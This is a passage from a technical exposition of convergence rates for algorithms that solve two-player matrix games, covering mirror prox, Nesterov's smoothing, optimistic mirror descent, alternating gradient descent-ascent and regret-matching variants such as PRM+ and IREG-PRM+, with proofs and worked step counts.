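where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product. We assume that r is strongly convex, in the sense that V(z, w) ≥ ½‖w − z‖² for some norm. Let Γ be the range of r, its largest value minus its smallest. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient map, so that g(z) and g(w) differ by at most L‖z − w‖ in the dual norm (the dual norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector of norm 1). The algorithm is:

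1. Start at the point z₀ where r is smallest.
2. Look ahead: let wₜ minimise (1/L)⟨g(zₜ), w⟩ + V(zₜ, w) over all strategy pairs w.
3. Move: let zₜ₊₁ minimise (1/L)⟨g(wₜ), z⟩ + V(zₜ, z) over all strategy pairs z.
4. After T rounds of steps 2 and 3, return the average of w₀, …, w_{T−1}.

Steps 2 and 3 both start from zₜ and differ only in the gradient they use. With entropy on simplices, each is a multiplicative weights update with step size 1/L. Each player computes the look-ahead against the opponent's current strategy and the move against the opponent's look-ahead strategy. One round requires two matvecs.

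Cohen, Sidford and Tian (2020), in *Relative Lipschitzness in Extragradient Methods and a Direct Recipe for Acceleration*, give a short proof of the convergence rate. It rests on one inequality. If w minimises ⟨h, w⟩ + V(z, w), then for every strategy pair u,

⟨h, w − u⟩ ≤ V(z, u) − V(w, u) − V(z, w).

This holds because moving from w towards u cannot lower the quantity that w minimises. Apply the inequality to the look-ahead step with u = zₜ₊₁, apply it to the move with an arbitrary u, and add the two results. The term V(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) cancels, which leaves

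(1/L)⟨g(wₜ), wₜ − u⟩ ≤ V(zₜ, u) − V(zₜ₊₁, u) + E,

where E = (1/L)⟨g(wₜ) − g(zₜ), wₜ − zₜ₊₁⟩ − V(zₜ, wₜ) − V(wₜ, zₜ₊₁).

The error E is never positive. By the definition of L, the inner product in E is at most L‖wₜ − zₜ‖·‖wₜ − zₜ₊₁‖, which is at most (L/2)(‖wₜ − zₜ‖² + ‖wₜ − zₜ₊₁‖²). Divided by L, this bound is no more than the sum of the two divergences subtracted in E.

Now add up the inequality over T rounds. The divergences to u telescope, so the sum of ⟨g(wₜ), wₜ − u⟩ is at most L·V(z₀, u), which is at most ΓL because z₀ minimises r. If wₜ = (xₜ, yₜ) and u = (x′, y′), the inner product equals y′ᵀAxₜ − yₜᵀAx′. Dividing by T and choosing the worst u turns the left side into the duality gap of the averages:

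gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ ΓL/T.

Nemirovski's original bound has an extra factor of √2. Without the look-ahead, the same calculation leaves an error per round that depends on the size of the gradient rather than its change between two nearby points. Reducing that error requires smaller steps, which brings the rate back to 1/√T. Nemirovski also proves rates between 1/√T and 1/T. If the gradient map changes by at most L‖z − w‖^σ for some σ between 0 and 1, the rate is T^(−(1+σ)/2).

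The proof uses the Lipschitz constant only to show that E ≤ 0 at the three points zₜ, wₜ and zₜ₊₁. Cohen and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition, relative Lipschitzness, which compares the gradient map directly with the divergence, without a norm. The step size can then be larger whenever the points visited satisfy the inequality. Karmarkar and colleagues later used this observation to build a method that needs fewer than 1/ε matvecs. Their method gets information about A from the rounds in which the inequality fails.

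### How the geometry changes the dependence on dimension

The bound ΓL/T depends on the choice of r twice, through its range and through the norm that defines L.

With negative entropy on both simplices, r is 0 when each player uses a single action and −log n − log m when both play uniformly, so Γ = log n + log m. Pinsker's inequality says that the divergence between two distributions is at least half the square of their 1-norm distance, the sum of the absolute differences. In this norm L is the largest entry of A in absolute value, because each entry of Aᵀ(y − y′) is a sum of entries of A weighted by the differences yᵢ − y′ᵢ. Hence

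gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ max|Aᵢⱼ|·(log n + log m)/T.

With half the squared Euclidean length, Γ = 1 − 1/(2n) − 1/(2m). This is below 1 in every dimension, but L is now the spectral norm of A, which can be as large as √(mn) when the entries lie between −1 and 1. The constant ΓL for three matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns shows the difference:

| Matrix | Entropy | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| identity | 13.8 | 1.0 |
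| independent random signs | 13.8 | about 63 |
| signs uᵢvⱼ, with half of the entries of u and of v equal to −1 | 13.8 | 999 |

The entropy bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, whatever the matrix. The Euclidean bound is better when the spectral norm is small, as for the identity matrix. But it can stay above 2 for the first several hundred rounds, where it is uninformative because no gap in these games exceeds 2.

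Players with different strategy sets can use different functions. If x ranges over a Euclidean ball and y over a simplex, using half the squared length for x and entropy for y gives Γ = ½ + log m, and L is the length of the longest row.

For some strategy sets, no strongly convex choice of r works well. In a box-simplex game, the minimiser picks n numbers between −1 and 1, and the maximiser picks a probability distribution. The natural norm on the box is the largest coordinate in absolute value, and Jambulapati and Tian (2023), in *Revisiting Area Convexity*, recall that every function that is strongly convex in this norm has a range of at least order n. Jonah Sherman avoided this problem in 2017 by requiring only a weaker condition on r, area convexity. In a later, simpler version of Sherman's function, each squared coordinate xⱼ² has the weight (|A|ᵀy)ⱼ, where |A| holds the absolute values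 of the entries of A. These weights add up to at most the largest row sum of |A|, so the range no longer grows with n. Jambulapati and Tian showed that O(L log m/ε) matvecs are enough, where L is that row sum. This removes a logarithmic factor from Sherman's running time. The improvement also applies to approximate maximum flow and optimal transport, which reduce to box-simplex games.

### Nesterov's smoothing and the excessive gap technique

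Yurii Nesterov reached the same rate in 2003 with a different method. The minimising player chooses x to minimise f(x), the largest entry of Ax. This function has kinks wherever two entries tie for the largest. Nemirovski notes that a method that uses only the values and subgradients of such a function may need on the order of 1/ε² evaluations in high dimensions. Nesterov's method avoids this lower bound because it also uses the fact that f is a maximum of linear functions with a known matrix.

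The first step is to replace the maximum by a softmax,

f_μ(x) = μ log((1/m) Σᵢ exp((Ax)ᵢ/μ)),

where μ > 0 controls the amount of smoothing. The softmax is never above f and never more than μ log m below it. Its gradient is Aᵀp, where p gives row i a probability proportional to exp((Ax)ᵢ/μ). Unlike a best reply, p also gives weight to entries that are nearly as large as the largest. The change of this gradient per unit of 1-norm distance is at most L²/μ, with L again the largest entry of A in absolute value.

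The second step is to minimise f_μ with an accelerated gradient method, which combines the current gradient with a weighted sum of earlier ones. On the simplex, with entropy as the regulariser, its error after T steps is at most 4(L²/μ)(log n)/T². Adding the error from smoothing gives a total of

μ log m + 4L² log n/(μT²).

A small μ makes the approximation accurate but the function hard to minimise. The sum of the two errors is smallest at μ = 2L√(log n/log m)/T, where it equals 4L√(log n · log m)/T. The minimiser's strategy is therefore within ε of optimal after 4L√(log n · log m)/ε steps. The 1/T rate needs acceleration, because ordinary gradient descent has a minimisation error of order L²/(μT), which makes the total error of order 1/√T even with the best μ.

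A second run with the roles exchanged finds a strategy for the maximiser, as Karmarkar and colleagues describe. Nesterov's analysis shows that the second run is unnecessary, because a weighted average of the distributions p, with more weight on later steps, is a good strategy for the maximiser. The bound above then applies to the whole duality gap.

The method must fix μ, and therefore the target accuracy, before it starts. Nesterov removed this requirement with the excessive gap technique, which smooths both players' problems. The duality gap is F(x) − G(y), where F(x) is the payoff when x faces a best reply and G(y) is the payoff when y does. Smoothing lowers F by at most μ₂ log m and raises G by at most μ₁ log n. The technique maintains a pair (x, y) for which the smoothed F is no larger than the smoothed G, the reverse of the usual order. The true gap is then at most μ₁ log n + μ₂ log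 m. Each step reduces one of the two parameters and adjusts the strategies so that the inequality still holds, and both parameters fall in proportion to 1/T.

### Optimistic mirror descent

Mirror prox and Nesterov's methods are optimisation algorithms run by someone who controls both players. Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues asked whether two players who see only their own payoffs could match the 1/T rate in a repeated game. They found a way to run the excessive gap technique under this restriction, but the players had to interleave their rounds on a careful schedule. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) proved in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* that a small change to multiplicative weights is enough.

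Let ℓₜ = Aᵀyₜ be the minimiser's losses in round t. In optimistic mirror descent, the minimiser predicts that the next losses will equal the latest ones and keeps a second sequence of points, x̂ₜ, to correct the prediction afterwards:

- play the xₜ that minimises η⟨ℓₜ₋₁, x⟩ + V(x̂ₜ₋₁, x);
- after seeing ℓₜ, set x̂ₜ to the x that minimises η⟨ℓₜ, x⟩ + V(x̂ₜ₋₁, x).

These two lines are the look-ahead and the move of mirror prox, except that the look-ahead reuses an old gradient, so each round needs one matvec instead of two. With entropy and a constant step size, they reduce to multiplicative weights with the latest loss counted twice. In the rock-paper-scissors example of the previous section, counting the payoffs of round 9 twice changes the totals from (2, −4, 2) to (3, −5, 2). With η = 0.1, this changes the strategy from about (0.39, 0.22, 0.39) to about (0.42, 0.19, 0.38).

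In 1980, L. D. Popov published a Euclidean method that reuses gradients in a similar way. *Popov Mirror-Prox for solving Variational Inequalities* (2024) extends it to general divergences and proves the same O(1/T) rate as mirror prox, though the bound has an additional term that depends on the two starting points.

The proof for optimistic mirror descent starts from the same calculation as for mirror prox, applied to each player separately. It leads to an inequality that Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, isolated and named RVU, for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". For the minimiser it reads

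R₁ ≤ α + β Σ‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖² − γ Σ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²,

with the largest entry as the norm for losses and the 1-norm for strategies. With entropy, the constants are α = (log n)/η, β = η and γ = 1/(4η). The β term is the price of wrong predictions, since it vanishes if the losses never change. The γ term comes from the divergences that mirror prox used to cancel its error, and it lowers the bound whenever the player moves. Ordinary multiplicative weights does not satisfy the inequality, because its β term contains the size of the losses and not their change.

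Against an arbitrary opponent the β term can grow in proportion to T. If both players use the algorithm, however, the minimiser's losses change only when the maximiser moves. No entry of ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ = Aᵀ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁) exceeds L‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖, and the same holds with the players exchanged. Adding the two bounds gives

R₁ + R₂ ≤ (log n + log m)/η + (ηL² − 1/(4η)) · Σ(‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖² + ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖²).

Each player's movement raises the opponent's bound and lowers the player's own. At η = 1/(2L) the two effects cancel exactly and the whole sum drops out, however much the players move. What remains is R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2L(log n + log m), a constant. The identity between regret and the duality gap then yields

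gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ 2L(log n + log m)/T.

The bound assumes that both players start by evaluating the payoffs at the uniform strategies and use the result as their first prediction. *Adaptivity and Universality* (2025) uses the same balance to choose the step size for a general algorithm that satisfies an inequality of this form.

The two players may run different algorithms, because the cancellation needs only the RVU inequality. Syrgkanis and colleagues also allow other predictions. Using the average of the last H losses, for example, raises the bound on the total regret by a factor of H.

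A fixed step size of 1/(2L) gives no useful protection against an opponent who deviates. Rakhlin and Sridharan therefore shrink the step size as prediction errors accumulate and mix in a little of the uniform strategy. This keeps the player's regret within a logarithmic factor of √T against any opponent. When both players cooperate, these changes add a term of order (log T)/T to the gap.

### Step counts for a game with 1,000 actions per player

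When n = m = 1,000, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the previous section's bound of 64 log N/ε² for multiplicative weights gives 4.4 million rounds (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.91). The constant in that bound is loose. Setting the prediction to zero in Rakhlin and Sridharan's regret bound limits each player's regret to √(2T log n), so 8 log n/ε² rounds are enough.

| Method | Bound on the gap | Steps | Matvecs |
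|---|---|---|---|
| multiplicative weights | √(8 log n/T) | 552,621 | 552,621 |
| mirror prox | 2 log n/T | 1,382 | 2,764 |
| smoothing with acceleration | 4 log n/T | 2,764 | 2,764 |
| optimistic multiplicative weights | 4 log n/T | 2,764 | 2,765 |

For a dense matrix, 2,764 matvecs take about 5.5 billion multiplications, compared with 1.1 trillion for multiplicative weights. A step of the smoothing method uses one product with A and one with Aᵀ, which the table counts as one matvec. But the second product depends on the result of the first, so the method needs two queries per step in the black-box model, or 5,528 in total.

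The three faster methods have almost equal matvec counts in this example because their bounds all amount to 4 log n/ε. This is smaller than the bound for multiplicative weights by a factor of 2/ε, which is 200 here. The advantage shrinks as ε grows and disappears at ε = 2, an accuracy that every pair of strategies achieves.

### Taking turns instead of predicting

Practitioners had long used a simpler modification, with no prediction or look-ahead step, in which the players update in turn and each responds to the other's newest strategy. In alternating gradient descent-ascent, the minimiser first moves from xₜ to the point of X closest to xₜ − ηAᵀyₜ. The maximiser then moves from yₜ to the point of Y closest to yₜ + ηAxₜ₊₁.

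In the example with payoff xy and no constraints, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant when the players alternate. For η below 2, they therefore circle the equilibrium on an ellipse and neither spiral outwards nor converge. Their average still converges at rate 1/T. Each step by the minimiser changes x by −ηyₜ, so the sum of the yₜ equals the total change in x divided by −η. That change is bounded because the players stay on the ellipse, and dividing by T gives an average y of order 1/(ηT).

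On a simplex this argument fails whenever a gradient step would leave the strategy set and the projection changes it. Until 2025 the best proven rate for the projected method was 1/√T, the same as for simultaneous updates. Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved the faster rate for games with an interior equilibrium (x*, y*), one in which both players use every action. Let p be the smallest probability in that equilibrium and ‖A‖ the spectral norm. If η is at most p/‖A‖, then

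gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (9 + 4η‖A‖)/(ηT).

The proof uses the energy ‖x − x*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² − ηyᵀAx. It first bounds the gaps at successive iterates by terms that telescope, plus an error that is positive only when a projection changes the step. It then shows that the energy falls by at least that error in every round. Since the energy is bounded, the errors have a finite sum. In rock-paper-scissors, the players first hit the edges of the strategy triangle, and the energy falls each time. They then settle into a cycle inside the triangle, and from that point the gap of the averages falls like 1/T.

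Without an interior equilibrium, the energy can rise in some rounds. Nan and colleagues therefore proved a local result that covers every matrix game. If the players start close enough to an equilibrium that uses as many actions as possible, the actions outside that equilibrium only lose probability, the total rise in energy stays bounded, and the rate is again 1/T. The step size can be as large as 1/(2‖A‖) in every game, but how close the players must start depends on the game.

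There is also numerical evidence for a global result. For each T from 5 to 50, semidefinite programs (optimisation problems over matrices) were used to compute the largest possible gap over all payoff matrices and convex strategy sets of bounded size. With the best step size, this worst-case gap approached a 1/T rate for alternating updates and followed 1/√T for simultaneous ones. In a million rounds on random matrix games with a constant step size, the alternating method showed the 1/T rate after a slow early phase, while the simultaneous method did not converge.

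In September 2026, Nan, Kroer and colleagues proved the general case in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, working with GPT-5.6 Sol and checking the result in Lean. They showed that the gap is at most 15/(2ηT) in every matrix game and from every starting point, provided that η is at most δ/(2√2‖A‖). Every matrix game has an equilibrium in which each unused action is strictly worse than the used ones, and δ is the smaller of two numbers at such an equilibrium: the lowest probability of any action in use, and the smallest payoff disadvantage of an unused action divided by ‖A‖. Apart from terms that telescope, the proof bounds the projection errors by half of the energy that the players lose by holding unused actions or dropping useful ones.

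The alternating method has the same rate as mirror prox but much worse constants. If the equilibrium of a game with 1,000 actions per player uses all of them, p is at most 1/1,000. Even with a spectral norm of 1, the smallest possible when the largest entry is 1, the 2025 bound requires about 900,000 steps for ε = 0.01. That is more steps than multiplicative weights needs, and over 300 times as many matvecs as mirror prox needs. The alternating method has a better guarantee than multiplicative weights only below about ε = 0.006.

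Averaging is still necessary. In the game with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), suppose the minimiser starts at (3/4, 1/4) and the maximiser at (1/2, 1/2). For every step size η up to 1/2, the gap of the current strategies never falls below 1/2, while the gap of the average strategies is at most 5/(4ηT).

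## Regret matching: an update without a step size, and its proof of rate 1/T

Regret matching needs no step size, whereas mirror prox, optimistic mirror descent and alternating gradient descent-ascent all need one that suits the payoff matrix. For each action, a player keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategies the player used. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the method in 2000, and the strongest poker programs use variants of it.

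### Three versions of the update

Consider the maximiser, whose actions have payoffs u = Ax in a given round. (The minimiser follows the same rules with u = −Aᵀy.) The player stores a vector r with one entry per action, all zero at the start. A round of regret matching (RM) has three steps:

1. Set the negative entries of r aside, rescale the positive ones to sum to 1, and play the resulting strategy y. If no entry is positive, play uniformly.
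2. Observe u and compute g = u − (uᵀy)·1, each action's payoff minus the player's expected payoff.
3. Add g to r.

Regret matching+ (RM+), which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, also resets the negative entries of r to zero after step 3. An action that did badly in the past can then be played again as soon as it does better than the current strategy. Predictive regret matching+ (PRM+), which Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2021, updates r as RM+ does but computes its strategy from r + g, with g from the latest round. It therefore counts the latest regrets twice, much as optimistic multiplicative weights does with the latest losses.

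In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the maximiser plays rock with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3, while the minimiser plays paper. Rock, paper and scissors would have earned −1, 0 and 1, and the maximiser's expected payoff is −2/3. Subtracting the expected payoff from each of the three gives g = (−1/3, 2/3, 5/3).

| | r before | r after | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM | (2, 1, −3) | (5/3, 5/3, −4/3) | (0.50, 0.50, 0) |
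| RM+ | (2, 1, 0) | (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| PRM+ | (2, 1, 0) | (5/3, 5/3, 5/3) | (0.19, 0.33, 0.48) |

RM still gives scissors probability zero because of its old total of −3, even though scissors was the best reply in this round. RM+ had already reset that total to zero. PRM+ adds g once more, which gives (4/3, 7/3, 10/3), so it plays scissors with the highest probability.

### Scale invariance and the general guarantee

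Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies g and r by ten, and the rescaling in step 1 cancels the factor. All three methods therefore play the same strategies, a property called scale invariance. Adding a constant to every payoff also leaves the strategies unchanged, because g contains only differences from the player's expected payoff. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size is not scale invariant, so its strategies can change when the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

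In a single matrix game this is a modest convenience, because one pass over A finds its largest entry. It matters more in games played in turns, where solvers run a separate copy of the method at each decision point and the payoffs at those points can differ greatly in size.

The basic guarantee for RM+ follows from a right angle. The strategy y is proportional to r, and the entries of g average to zero under y, so g is perpendicular to r. By Pythagoras, and because resetting negative entries only shortens a vector, ‖r‖² grows by at most ‖g‖² per round, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The resets also mean that each entry of r is at least the true total regret for that action. After T rounds, then,

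regret ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ √(Σ‖gₜ‖²) ≤ 2L√(dT),

where d is the player's number of actions and L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The gap of the average strategies is at most 2L(√m + √n)/√T.

This is the same rate as for multiplicative weights, but with √d in place of √(log d). With 1,000 actions per player, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives 160 million rounds, compared with about 553,000 for multiplicative weights. RM+ usually converges much faster than its bound.

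*Regret Matching+* (Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2023) describes RM+ as projected gradient descent on the vector r over the nonnegative vectors. The step size has no effect on play, because it only rescales r. PRM+, the optimistic version, also has O(√T) regret against any opponent, and it satisfies an inequality like RVU, the one behind the 1/T rate of optimistic mirror descent. But that inequality measures the movement of r, whereas the opponent's payoffs depend on the movement of the strategy.

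### A 3-by-3 game on which PRM+ slows down

A change in r and the resulting change in the strategy can differ greatly in size. Suppose r = (100, 0), so the player uses only action 1. A regret of 0.3 for action 2 changes the strategy to about (0.997, 0.003). With r = (0.1, 0), the same regret changes it to (0.25, 0.75). The norm of r thus acts as the inverse of a step size.

In RM+ the norm of r never falls. Because the regret vector g is perpendicular to r, the inner product of the new vector with r is at least ‖r‖², so the new vector is at least as long as r. In PRM+ the strategy is proportional to the positive part of r plus the previous round's regrets, so the new regrets need not be perpendicular to r. Suppose r = (1, 1), and in the last round action 2 paid 1 more than action 1 while the player used both equally. The regrets from that round are (−1/2, 1/2), so the player now uses (1/4,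 3/4). If action 2 pays 1 more again, the new regrets are (−3/4, 1/4) and r becomes (1/4, 5/4). Its norm falls from 1.41 to 1.27 because the prediction was right.

A small r means a small regret, so the player with the unstable strategy does not suffer. The opponent does, because the opponent's payoffs now jump from round to round. Farina and colleagues found a game in which this happens:

| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
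|---|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **row 2** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **row 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The game has value 1/4 and only one equilibrium, in which the minimiser plays the columns with probabilities (1/3, 5/12, 1/4) and the maximiser plays the rows with probabilities (1/12, 1/12, 5/6). When both players used PRM+, the maximiser's strategy kept cycling through large changes while the minimiser's changed by about 10⁻⁵ per round. The maximiser's regret stayed near zero, and the minimiser's grew almost like √T.

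Convergence slowed after about 10,000 rounds. In a line fitted to the last million rounds, the gap shrank like T^(−0.496) for PRM+ and T^(−0.497) for RM+ with alternating updates, even though the averages weighted later rounds more heavily. The slowest earlier result for RM+ was T^(−0.74), and no game was known on which PRM+ converged slowly. These exponents are fits to finite runs and don't prove a lower bound.

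The cancellation in the proof for optimistic mirror descent depends on a fixed step size. In PRM+, the norm of r takes the place of the inverse step size, and it can shrink to nearly zero while the strategy keeps changing by large amounts between iterations.

### Smoothing and what it costs

One repair is to keep r away from zero, and Farina and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first restarts the method from a fixed positive vector whenever every entry of r is at or below the corresponding entry of that vector. This limits each player's regret to order T^(1/4). The second, smooth PRM+, projects r onto the nonnegative vectors whose entries sum to at least 1. The sum of the players' regrets then stays bounded, so the gap of the average strategies is O(1/T).

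This variant of PRM+ needs a step size, which scales the regrets before they enter r. Because the threshold is fixed at 1, the scaling affects play, and the method is no longer scale-invariant. For two players with payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof uses a step size of 1/(2√2·d^(3/2)), where d is the larger number of actions. With 1,000 actions, that is about 10⁻⁵. The projection also takes O(d log d) operations because it sorts the entries, whereas ordinary PRM+ needs O(d) between matrix-vector products.

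On 30 random games of size 30 by 40, smooth PRM+ performed about as well as PRM+ and much better than RM+. However, these tests used step sizes from 0.1 to 10, at least 70 times the step size for which the 1/T rate is proved. A variant with a mirror-prox-style look-ahead was more sensitive to the step size and did no better than RM+ at the larger values. Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothing hurts performance in practice because regret matching is fast partly due to its abrupt moves. No such loss appeared in the random matrix games.

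### IREG-PRM+: a norm that cannot fall

Zhang and colleagues found a way to keep the norm from falling without adding a parameter. Their method, increasing-regret extra-gradient predictive regret matching+ (IREG-PRM+), shifts all entries of the predicted vector by the same amount. In each round the maximiser does the following, and the minimiser does the same:

1. Rescale r to get a look-ahead strategy ỹ.
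2. Compute the predicted payoffs û = Ax̃ against the opponent's look-ahead strategy x̃.
3. Form r + û − γ·1, with the number γ chosen so that the positive part of this vector has the same norm as r. Rescale the positive part to get the strategy y.
4. Observe the actual payoffs u = Ax. Take the prediction error u − û, subtract its average under y, add the result to the vector from step 3, and reset negative entries to zero. This is the new r.

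As long as r is zero, the player ignores predictions and plays uniformly. Step 3 preserves the norm by construction. Step 4 is an ordinary RM+ update with the prediction error in place of the payoffs, so the norm cannot fall there either. In the two-action example with r = (1, 1) and û = (0, 1), the shift that preserves the norm is γ = 0.634. It gives the vector (0.366, 1.366), whose norm is still 1.41, and the strategy (0.21, 0.79). If the prediction is right, step 4 leaves the vector unchanged, whereas under PRM+ the norm would drop to 1.27.

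Finding γ is a one-dimensional problem with a closed-form answer once the player knows which entries stay positive. If they are the k largest, with sum S and sum of squares Q, then

γ = (S − √(S² − k(Q − ‖r‖²)))/k.

To find k, the algorithm splits the entries at their median, tests the formula on the upper half, and uses the result to choose which half to search next. Each test handles half as many entries as the last, so the total time is linear in the number of actions. This is still slower than the few simple operations of PRM+, but for a large dense matrix the products with A take most of the time.

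### The proof of rate 1/T

Let eₜ be the prediction error in round t, centred as in step 4. Starting from r = 0, Zhang and colleagues prove that a player with d actions has

regret ≤ √(Σ‖eₜ‖²) − (1/(2d)) Σ ‖rₜ‖·‖yₜ − ỹₜ‖².

The first term is the RM+ bound with errors in place of payoffs. To explain the negative term, we can treat the prediction as if RM+ received it in a huge number of tiny pieces. Each piece moves r at a right angle to its current direction, so the norm of r stays constant and r ends exactly at the vector in step 3. The stored regrets are then correct for a player who moved gradually from ỹ to y while the predicted payoffs arrived. The real player earns more by receiving all of these payoffs at y, so r overstates the true regret, by 0.155 in each entry in the two-action example. The negative term is a lower bound on the sum of these overstatements.

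Now let P² be the sum of ‖xₜ − x̃ₜ‖² + ‖yₜ − ỹₜ‖² over all rounds. The maximiser's prediction error is A(xₜ − x̃ₜ), apart from the centring, and the minimiser's has the same form. The positive terms for the two players therefore add up to at most C(1 + P) for some constant C. The norms never fall below their first nonzero values, so the negative terms add up to at least βP² for some β > 0. The sum of the regrets cannot be negative, which gives

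0 ≤ R₁ + R₂ ≤ C(1 + P) − βP².

For large P the right side would be negative, so P must stay below a constant however long the players continue. The sum of the regrets is then bounded, so the gap of the average strategies is O(1/T). For PRM+, the argument fails at β because the norm has no positive lower bound.

The bound on P also implies that in at least one of the first T rounds, both players end up within O(1/√T) of their look-ahead strategies. Predictions move a strategy this little only if no action would earn much more than the current strategy, so the gap in that round is O(1/√T). This is a best-iterate rate, so the latest pair of strategies may have a larger gap.

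The constants are large. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, derive an explicit upper bound on the two norms, and the sum of these norms is at least T times the gap. With 1,000 actions per player, a spectral norm of 1 and initial regret vectors of norm 1, the upper bound is about 4.3 million, so reaching ε = 0.01 takes up to 430 million rounds. Mirror prox needs at most 1,382 rounds, and even the general bound for RM+ is below 430 million. Shorter initial vectors can make the upper bound on the norms larger, because β is proportional to the initial vectors' norms. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a constant polynomial in m and n is possible.

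### One matvec per round, and updates in turn

IREG-PRM+ uses two matrix-vector products per round, as mirror prox does. Reusing the last observed payoffs as the prediction would remove one of them, but the prediction error would then depend on the opponent's whole movement since the last round. The negative term offsets only the movement from the look-ahead strategy to the played one. Sullins and Kash (2026) show in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* that the square of the remaining movement, from the played strategy to the next look-ahead strategy, is at most a constant times the relative increase in the norm.

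The growth of the regret vectors is self-limiting because, when a vector is long, the strategy moves little and a given prediction error adds little to the norm. Once the product of the two players' norms is large enough, the negative terms outweigh further growth, so both norms stay bounded. The 1/T average rate and the T^(−1/2) best-iterate rate therefore hold with one matrix-vector product per round, whether the players update simultaneously or in turn.

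When the players update in turn, they measure their regrets at different pairs of strategies, so the identity between regret and the duality gap no longer holds. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, restore it by evaluating each player's old and new strategies against the same opponent strategy. They also show that if PRM+ adds g/2 instead of g when it computes a strategy, the norm of r may fall, but ‖rₜ‖² − ½‖rₜ − rₜ₋₁‖² never decreases. This is enough to prove a 1/T rate with alternating updates, without γ.

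One half is the only fixed multiplier for which their version of the RVU inequality holds on every bounded sequence of payoffs. Other multipliers may still converge quickly when two players use the same method. Nguyen and colleagues ran alternating PRM+ for a million rounds on one 3-by-3 game, and the gap of the averages shrank roughly like 1/T even while both norms were falling. Alternating PRM+ is one of the fastest methods in practice, but it has no general convergence guarantee.

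### AdOGD and the likeness to gradient descent

If the norm of r is an inverse step size, gradient descent with a similar step size should behave like regret matching. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with adaptive optimistic gradient descent (AdOGD). It is optimistic mirror descent with half the squared length as the distance-generating function and the step size

ηₜ = 1/√(Σ ‖u_τ − û_τ‖²),

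where the sum runs over the rounds τ before t. Until the first prediction error the step size is infinite, and the player simply chooses a best reply. Multiplying the payoffs by ten makes the step size ten times smaller, so AdOGD is scale-invariant too. Unlike regret matching, it works on any convex compact strategy set, provided that the player can compute projections onto it.

The proof has the same structure as the one for IREG-PRM+. A player's regret is at most a constant times the square root of the summed squared prediction errors, minus a constant times the summed squared movements. The movements now include the part that the first analysis of IREG-PRM+ left out, so predicting with the last payoffs is enough, and each round takes one matrix-vector product. The average iterate again converges at rate 1/T and the best iterate at rate T^(−1/2). The constant contains the inverse of the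 first prediction error, so it is large when that error is small. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the 1/T rate also holds with alternating updates.

The likeness is visible in the RM+ update itself. Dividing it by the sum of the entries of r, and treating that sum as equal before and after the round, gives

yₜ₊₁ ≈ [yₜ + ηₜ(uₜ − (uₜᵀyₜ)·1)]₊, with ηₜ = 1/(sum of the entries of rₜ),

where [·]₊ replaces negative entries by zero. This is nearly a projected gradient step. Subtracting the expected payoff roughly keeps the entries summing to 1, and the clipping roughly does the rest of the projection onto the simplex. The norm of r is in turn roughly √(Σ‖g_τ‖²), the usual adaptive step size without predictions. In both IREG-PRM+ and AdOGD, the step size falls at first and then settles at a positive value, because the prediction errors have a finite sum of squares. Li and Huang use this to explain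 why the individual strategies of IREG-PRM+ converge linearly near a unique equilibrium under a condition on the limiting step size.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that little is special about regret matching beyond a well-chosen step size. Their benchmarks support this view, since AdOGD mostly performed about as well as IREG-PRM+ without using the regrets of individual actions. The derivation is only heuristic because it assumes that r barely changes in length between rounds. This assumption fails when r is short, which is when PRM+ becomes unstable.

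## Convergence proofs below 1/ε: algorithms that learn the matrix as they go

For about twenty years, every known method for matrix games needed at least on the order of 1/ε matvecs. Mirror prox, Nesterov's smoothing and optimistic mirror descent all have this rate. For games on two simplices, Karmarkar and colleagues reduced the count to ε^(−8/9) in 2025 and to ε^(−2/3) in 2026. Both counts leave out constants and powers of the logarithms of m, n and 1/ε. The new algorithms take longer steps than mirror prox safely can. When a long step fails, they use the failure to learn part of the payoff matrix.

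### Why 1/ε looked final

Three earlier results suggested that no method could beat 1/ε. Daskalakis and colleagues had proved that if two players see only the payoffs against strategies they have played, their regret per round cannot fall faster than 1/T. Guzmán and Nemirovski had proved that minimising a general function as smooth as Nesterov's softmax takes on the order of 1/ε gradients. Every method also needs 1/ε queries in the worst case on the wider class of problems that mirror prox can solve, those with any Lipschitz gradient map.

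None of these results covers an algorithm that controls both players and uses the form yᵀAx of the payoff. For that setting, the best lower bound on two simplices in 2025 was only ε^(−2/5). The form of the payoff helps because the gradients are linear. Once an algorithm has computed Ax and Ax′, it can find the product of A with any linear combination of x and x′ without another query. For a general function, the gradient at one point may reveal little about the gradient elsewhere. In the extreme case, an algorithm can query one pure strategy after another, recover all of A in min(m, n) matvecs, and compute an equilibrium without further queries. A large game has too many actions for this, but it is enough to learn the parts of A that force mirror prox to take small steps.

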